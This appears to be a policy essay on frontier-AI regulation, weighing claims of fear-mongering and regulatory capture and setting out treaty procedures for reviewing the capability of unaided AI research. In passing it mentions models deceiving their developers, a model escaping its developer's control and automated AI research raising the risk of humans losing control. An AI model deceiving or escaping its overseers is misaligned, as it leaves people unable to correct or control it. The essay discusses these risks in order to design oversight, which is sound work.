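Some critics suspect AI companies of the opposite tactic, exaggerating danger to get rules that favour them. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

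Sacks argues that compliance has fixed costs, which large companies can absorb but start-ups cannot. If testing cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's reported revenue but all the revenue of a company that earned $20 million. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models.

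Exemptions are a good way to protect small companies, but a growing rival would still face the full cost as it approached the leaders. They also leave a safety gap. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

Kahn defends regulation by comparing AI with food safety. Restaurant chains probably find compliance easier than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, so regulation and competition can coexist. But opening a restaurant is far cheaper than training an advanced model, so AI has fewer potential competitors to lose.

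In September 2026, Sacks also argued that companies worried about AI could slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Anthropic has slowed down a little. Amodei wrote that it had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind, so Amodei wants a law that binds everyone.

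Liability depends on the injured person proving the case. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that claims about AI systems often fail before trial. Claimants need evidence to persuade a court to order disclosure, but can get that evidence only through disclosure. Relying on liability would therefore leave developers largely in control of the evidence.

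Critics whose politics differ from Sacks's share part of his suspicion. In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, Ringer (2026) accuses the companies of trying to "launder responsibility for tools they created". Hiscott describes a cynical reading in which companies overstate the risks to look like the only ones able to manage them. Regulators might then rely on the companies for guidance and give them more control over their own oversight.

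Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people without company ties are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Alexander also notes that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and calls the supposed plot "incredibly dumb" as a business strategy. Kahn reports a complaint that supports this last point. The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres.

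Alexander makes it hard to believe that the companies invented the fear. But a sincere person can still favour rules that suit his company, and a survey about the future of AI cannot confirm what a company reports about a particular model. Sacks may also have interests at stake, since venture capitalists invest in the kind of start-ups he wants to protect.

A company can also exaggerate some things while understating others. Warnings about the future of AI can attract investors and influence legislation, while reassurance about a model already on sale protects revenue. Anthropic has warned loudly about AI that improves itself, but in its public report of August 2026 it left out its own doubt about how far AI had sped up its research. A review committee therefore cannot assume a company that warns about AI in general will be equally frank about its own models.

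### What would count as evidence

The clearest proof of manufactured doubt would be internal records showing that a developer accepted that a model had a dangerous capability while telling a regulator this was uncertain. Hidden payments to scientists who argued that it was uncertain, or instructions to test a model weakly so that it scored below a legal limit, would also be strong evidence.

Some critics already consider the resemblance proved. Guest (2026) writes in *We've been here before!* that there is much to suggest AI companies are "knowingly" misleading the public, citing earlier industries' record of deception and the myths that make computers seem intelligent. This evidence supports a suspicion that companies oversell AI more than a suspicion that they hide what it can do. Meta's selective leaderboard testing also fits the first suspicion, because it made Meta's models look stronger.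 Casper and colleagues document undisclosed ties and missing information, but they cite no company record showing a plan to create doubt about a capability.

The lack of such a record for AI companies is only weak evidence of innocence. Litigation revealed the tobacco companies' plans decades after they made them, and no AI company has yet faced a treaty listing that it might want to delay. AI companies may also keep fewer written records. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning companies that an engineer's email about a design risk could help an opponent in court. Staff who follow such advice may discuss a dangerous test result without writing it down.

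## Procedures that would protect an AI listing review

A committee reviewing an AI capability could not wait decades for lawsuits to reveal the evidence, so it would need rules that uncover it during the review. No treaty lists AI capabilities, so nobody has tried such rules on AI, but a hypothetical case can show what each rule would do.

Suppose that governments have adopted a treaty modelled on the Stockholm Convention, with a review committee and a COP. One member nominates the capability of carrying out AI research unaided. A model has this capability if, given only a goal and a computing budget, it can choose experiments, run them, interpret the results and produce a better model without human ideas or corrections. If the capability were listed, governments would have to stop companies from using such a model to develop its successors unless the COP had granted an exemption. The nomination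 has a reasonable basis, since according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, systems that could fully build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. Suppose also that a developer denies that its newest, unreleased model has the capability.

### Screening the nomination

The nominating government can test public models, but the best evidence concerns a model it cannot use. The developer can therefore call the nomination speculative, and the developer's home government can ask the committee to set the nomination aside until someone demonstrates the whole capability.

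A low standard of evidence at this stage would prevent that. The committee could accept a nomination on credible evidence that some model had the capability or might soon acquire it. Partial test results, company statements and reports from staff would all count. Screening imposes no restrictions, so a mistake would mainly waste the committee's time. Governments might submit weak nominations to harass a rival's companies, but a yearly limit on each government's nominations would contain this.

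The developer could also argue about whether a model works "unaided" if an engineer approves each batch of experiments. The question is fair, but a company could raise a new version of it after every test. The committee should fix the definition, and the result that would satisfy it, before it sees any evidence. It might choose 20 research projects that the developer's staff had finished but never published, so that the model could not have learned the answers in training. The model would meet the definition if it matched the staff's results on at least ten. The cut-off is arbitrary, and a model that matched nine might be nearly as worrying, but the developer and its critics would know in advance what evidence was enough.

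### Getting the evidence

The developer could delay most easily during the risk review, because it holds the model and the records of how its staff use it. It could offer evaluators a weaker version, limit their computing time or spend months negotiating a contract. Anthropic has given METR much better access, but did so voluntarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the US Senate in a letter that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says METR and two other testing groups, Apollo Research and Transluce, "survive on whatever access they can negotiate".

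If access were guaranteed, the committee would not have to negotiate with developers for it. Each member government would require its developers to give the committee's evaluators access to the most capable internal version of a model, with the same tools and computing power that the company's own researchers use. Evaluators would also need usage records showing how often people correct the model's work. The company would have to provide staff time and expensive computing, and would run some risk of a leak.

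Companies object most to the risk of exposing trade secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the audits and data-sharing in a June 2026 draft bill could create that risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Evaluators could reduce it by working on the company's premises and taking no files away. The committee could then publish their conclusions and list the subjects on which it had withheld evidence. Outside scientists still could not check the withheld evidence, so a second team should examine it before the committee relies on it.

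A developer that gives outside evaluators access can still run its own tests and submit only the most convenient results. Suppose its model can do research unaided, but each test has a 30% chance of missing this. If the developer runs ten tests, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will miss it, and the developer can submit only that one. If developers had to register each test before running it, the register would reveal the other nine.

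Since 2021, European food law has required companies seeking approval for products such as pesticides to notify the EU's food safety authority of their studies before starting them. If a company leaves out a study without good reason, its application is invalid, and the authority waits six months after a corrected submission before assessing it. This penalty works because applicants want quick approval. A developer facing a listing would welcome the delay, so the committee should instead disregard any favourable test that the developer did not register. AI companies test their models constantly, and registering every test would give the committee too many entries to review. Companies could register only the tests they might submit and keep automatic logs of the rest for evaluators to search.

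A register would not reveal results from before the nomination, so the treaty would also need a duty to hand over unfavourable findings. American law imposed such a duty on DuPont, but the company's settlement for breaking it was small compared with its income from PFOA. The June draft bill set a penalty of $1 million per violation. At its reported annual revenue of $65 billion, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, so penalties would have to rise with revenue to deter violations.

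The duty to report should also apply before anyone is hurt. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* indicates that California and New York generally define a reportable "critical safety incident" by actual harm, except in some cases where a model deceives its developer. A model that quietly did a month of research on its own might harm nobody and so trigger no report.

A company could comply by sending a hundred thousand pages, so the committee could require a senior executive to sign a short statement of the results that most contradict the company's position. A false statement would also be much easier to prove later than an intention to mislead.

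Staff could reveal results that nobody wrote down, but they need protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the dangers that worried Kokotajlo were not illegal. In the invented case, having a model that can do research unaided would not be illegal either.

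The treaty could require each member to protect employees who report a nominated capability to the committee, void contracts that forbid such reports, and make employers prove that a later dismissal had another cause. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, so the committee should treat a report as a reason to look for records or run a test, not as proof of the capability. These protections would depend on national courts, because a treaty committee cannot reinstate a dismissed employee.

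### When a developer refuses access

None of these duties helps if the developer refuses to comply and pays the fine instead. The committee could then presume that the model has the capability until the developer shows otherwise. Trade investigators use a similar rule when an exporter accused of selling below a fair price will not provide its figures. They may decide on the facts available, which can leave the exporter worse off than if it had cooperated.

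The presumption puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence. It also makes refusal informative, because developers whose models cannot do unaided research have something to gain by letting evaluators in. Suppose ten developers have comparable models, and three of the models have this capability. Five of the seven developers without it let the evaluators in, and the other five developers refuse. Three of the five that refuse have the capability, which is 60%, compared with 30% of all ten.

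But two of those five would face undeserved controls. They might have refused because they wanted to protect a trade secret or because their government forbade them to cooperate. The committee should therefore offer secure testing first and lift the presumption as soon as evaluators finish testing. It should also presume only what the missing evidence could have shown. For example, a company's withholding of its research records is no reason to presume that its model can design a weapon.

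### Who tests, and who pays

Testers who depend on a developer for their next contract have a reason to go easy on it. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a second-hand account of the leaked text. That condition would prevent a company from paying for a favorable result, but the company could still hire a different evaluator the following year.

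Pooled funding would separate developers' payments from the choice of testers. Developers would pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and the treaty's secretariat would choose the testers. At Anthropic's reported revenue, a levy of 0.1% would raise $65 million a year from that company alone. Developers would have to pay for tests they did not want. The secretariat would also need safeguards in how it chose testers, because always hiring the most experienced teams would favour those that industry had already supported.

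Governments could instead run the tests themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that this might be faster and more independent while only about five companies build the most advanced models. It also warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the agency's staff and tools. The *Washington Examiner* article argues for licensed private testers because adequate tests do not exist yet and competition might produce them. In a treaty review, the agency with the best access would usually belong to the developer's home government, which may not want the listing. A pooled fund could pay for teams with members from several countries.

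Every tester and committee member should declare financial and professional ties, and a separate panel should decide which ties disqualify them. Banning everyone who had ever taken company money would leave few experts, and people move between employers quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of California's AI law, listed 13 writers and five advisers. By publication, one writer had moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI, both after finishing their work on the paper.

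The committee could bar people with industry ties from the past few years from drafting or voting but still question them as witnesses, as IARC does with its invited specialists. It would lose some of the best-informed voters but could still draw on their knowledge. It also needs a rule on shareholdings. Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded, and an expert may own a few through a pension fund without knowing it, so the rule should exempt small indirect holdings.

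### The governments' decision

The developer has now cooperated, and the evaluators report that its model matched the staff's results on 12 of the 20 projects. The developer's home government asks for one more round of tests because a newer version behaves differently. Another version will be ready when those tests finish, so the government could repeat its request indefinitely.

A deadline works only if missing it has a consequence. The treaty could allow 30 days for screening and 90 for the risk review. If the committee had not finished by then, the capability would be listed provisionally, and the COP would have to vote at a special session within another 90 days. The procedure would take seven months, compared with four years for the quickest PFAS listings. Delay would no longer keep the model free of controls, so the developer would want the review to finish.

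The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs offers a precedent. Under it, a United Nations commission can require governments to apply provisional controls to a substance while the World Health Organization (WHO) is still assessing it.

Provisional listing burdens developers whose models turn out to be harmless and gives supporters of a listing a reason to stall too, so it should lapse if the COP does not confirm it in time. The committee would also need enough staff to do in 90 days what chemical committees do in a year or more, and it would still have to decide before some genuine questions were resolved.

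At the COP, the home government formally objects. Under the Rotterdam Convention's consensus rule, that objection would block the listing, as objections have for chrysotile. Under a three-fourths majority rule, the objector and its allies would need more than a quarter of the votes to block it. The drug commission can decide by a smaller majority, and in 2020 it voted 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from the drug convention's strictest schedule.

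Majority voting would help less with AI than with asbestos, because it can stop a government from blocking a listing but can't make that government carry it out. Many countries import chrysotile and can refuse it, whereas a listing of unaided AI research has to bind the few countries where companies train the most advanced models. If those governments lost a vote, they might opt out or leave the treaty, and the capability would remain uncontrolled in the countries that have it.

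With the listing about to pass, the home government asks for an exemption for "safety research". The request is hard to refuse, because models that can do research on their own might help make later models safer. It is also hard to limit, because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. Anthropic already has to make a similar distinction. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to improve the capabilities of future models.

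Governments asked for PFOA exemptions at the last minute, when nobody could examine them. An AI treaty could bar the COP from granting any exemption that the review committee had not examined. The applicant would have to name the projects that needed the exemption, show that other models could not do the work and accept an end date. Some developers would discover a legitimate use too late and have to stop work until the next review. A 60-day procedure for urgent requests would shorten the wait without moving the decision back to the conference floor.

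### Laws and proposals in December 2026

| Measure | Legal force | What outsiders would get |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The act is binding; the code is voluntary | The European Commission can demand documents and access to models; signatories promise outside testing, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on large developers | Published safety policies and incident reports to the state, but no compulsory outside audit |
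| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the US Congress | Government evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | US bill, not law | Independent tests, and government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | US bill, not law | Independent tests, but no binding federal safety standards |
| Amodei's November plan | Proposal | Tests by agencies or licensed bodies, and evaluators inside companies |
| Paris Call | Non-binding declaration | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
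| UN scientific panel on AI | Advisory body | Reports based on existing research |

Only the European and Californian laws now bind developers, and neither would guarantee the evidence that the hypothetical nomination needs. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise independent testing of the riskiest models, but they can skip it if they search for a qualified evaluator and find none, or if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The act mostly covers models on the European market, so it might not cover a research model that a developer kept in-house.

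SB 53 reaches further inside the company by requiring large developers to regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. It also protects employees in safety roles who report a catastrophic danger, even if no law has been broken. Ziosi and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify", because companies design their own safeguards and disclose evidence that the state can check. They conclude that California still needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and a response to AI that automates AI research. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among regulators on getting developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. These published frameworks are useful to a committee, but developers still choose which tests to run.

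Of the three US proposals, the SAFE AI Act would do the most about the nominated capability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would let a federal agency limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so a developer could not avoid a test by postponing a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Sara Jacobs's office, also lists civil penalties and mandatory incident reports. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, but the government could halt a dangerous model almost immediately.

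The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts leave testing to independent organisations. None of the three would override stronger state laws. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state rules on audits and incident reports. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If the companies choose and pay the auditors, pooled funding would still be needed.

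Amodei's November plan is much stronger than the draft bill his company circulated the month before. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. According to Bot Mutiny, the draft would have let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A model's ability to do AI research unaided would not have been sufficient grounds by itself.

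In November, by contrast, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block internal training as well as releases, and that companies wait before using a new model to help build better ones. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would also assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Another part of the plan, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses, would keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with the new law. That matters for evidence because lawsuits can force companies to disclose internal documents.

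The international measures are weaker. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call in November 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the call promises shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

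The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025, separately from the panel on chemicals. The AI panel's 40 members serve as individuals and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. But the panel reviews existing research and has no right to see a company's unpublished results, so it could support a nomination but not settle it.

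### False alarms and ageing evidence

Listing a capability that no model yet has would burden developers little, because the controls apply only to models that have it. Wrongly deciding that a model has it could seriously harm that model's developer. Suppose that evaluators test 20 models, two of which can do unaided research, and that the test detects the ability 90% of the time but also flags 10% of the models that lack it. On average it will flag 1.8 models correctly and 1.8 wrongly, so half of the flags will be false. If a second team repeats the test and the committee acts only when both teams flag a model, 90% of the models it acts on will have the ability, provided the teams do not make the same mistakes. The chance of missing a capable model rises from 10% to 19%, which is a reason to require a second test before permanent controls but not before provisional ones. Developers should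 also be able to appeal. In his plan, Amodei calls for a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which would protect companies from a hostile government as well as from a faulty test.

Negative AI test results can go out of date within months, because a capability that every model lacked in March may appear in a model released by September. A positive result stays valid because once a model has done unaided research, the capability exists, even if later models fail the test. The committee could therefore give negative results an expiry date and let positive ones stand unless someone found a flaw in the test. A developer could not then defend a new model by citing last year's negative results. The test will also become outdated, so the committee should be able to update it by majority vote without reopening the listing, much as the Montreal Protocol's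 members adjust their controls.

### Governments that shield their companies

A developer's home government can obstruct a review even if the developer wants to cooperate. The temporary American restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026 applied to all foreign nationals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A similar order during a treaty review would shut out most of an international evaluation team.

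Governments do have secrets to protect, since a model's weights or a new method of attack could help an enemy. The treaty could let a host government vet evaluators and object to individuals, as long as it accepted replacements within a fixed time. If it refused everyone, the committee would apply the same presumption as it would to a company that did the same. The presumption would apply even if the developer were blameless, because it concerns what the model can do.

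A government that never joined the treaty would have no duty to admit anyone. The members could restrict trade with its developers, as the Montreal Protocol's members did with countries outside that treaty. But a company might use a model only for research and never sell it, and in that case a ban on importing the model would achieve nothing. Members would have to restrict the later models built with it, and they would need the developer's records to know which models those were.
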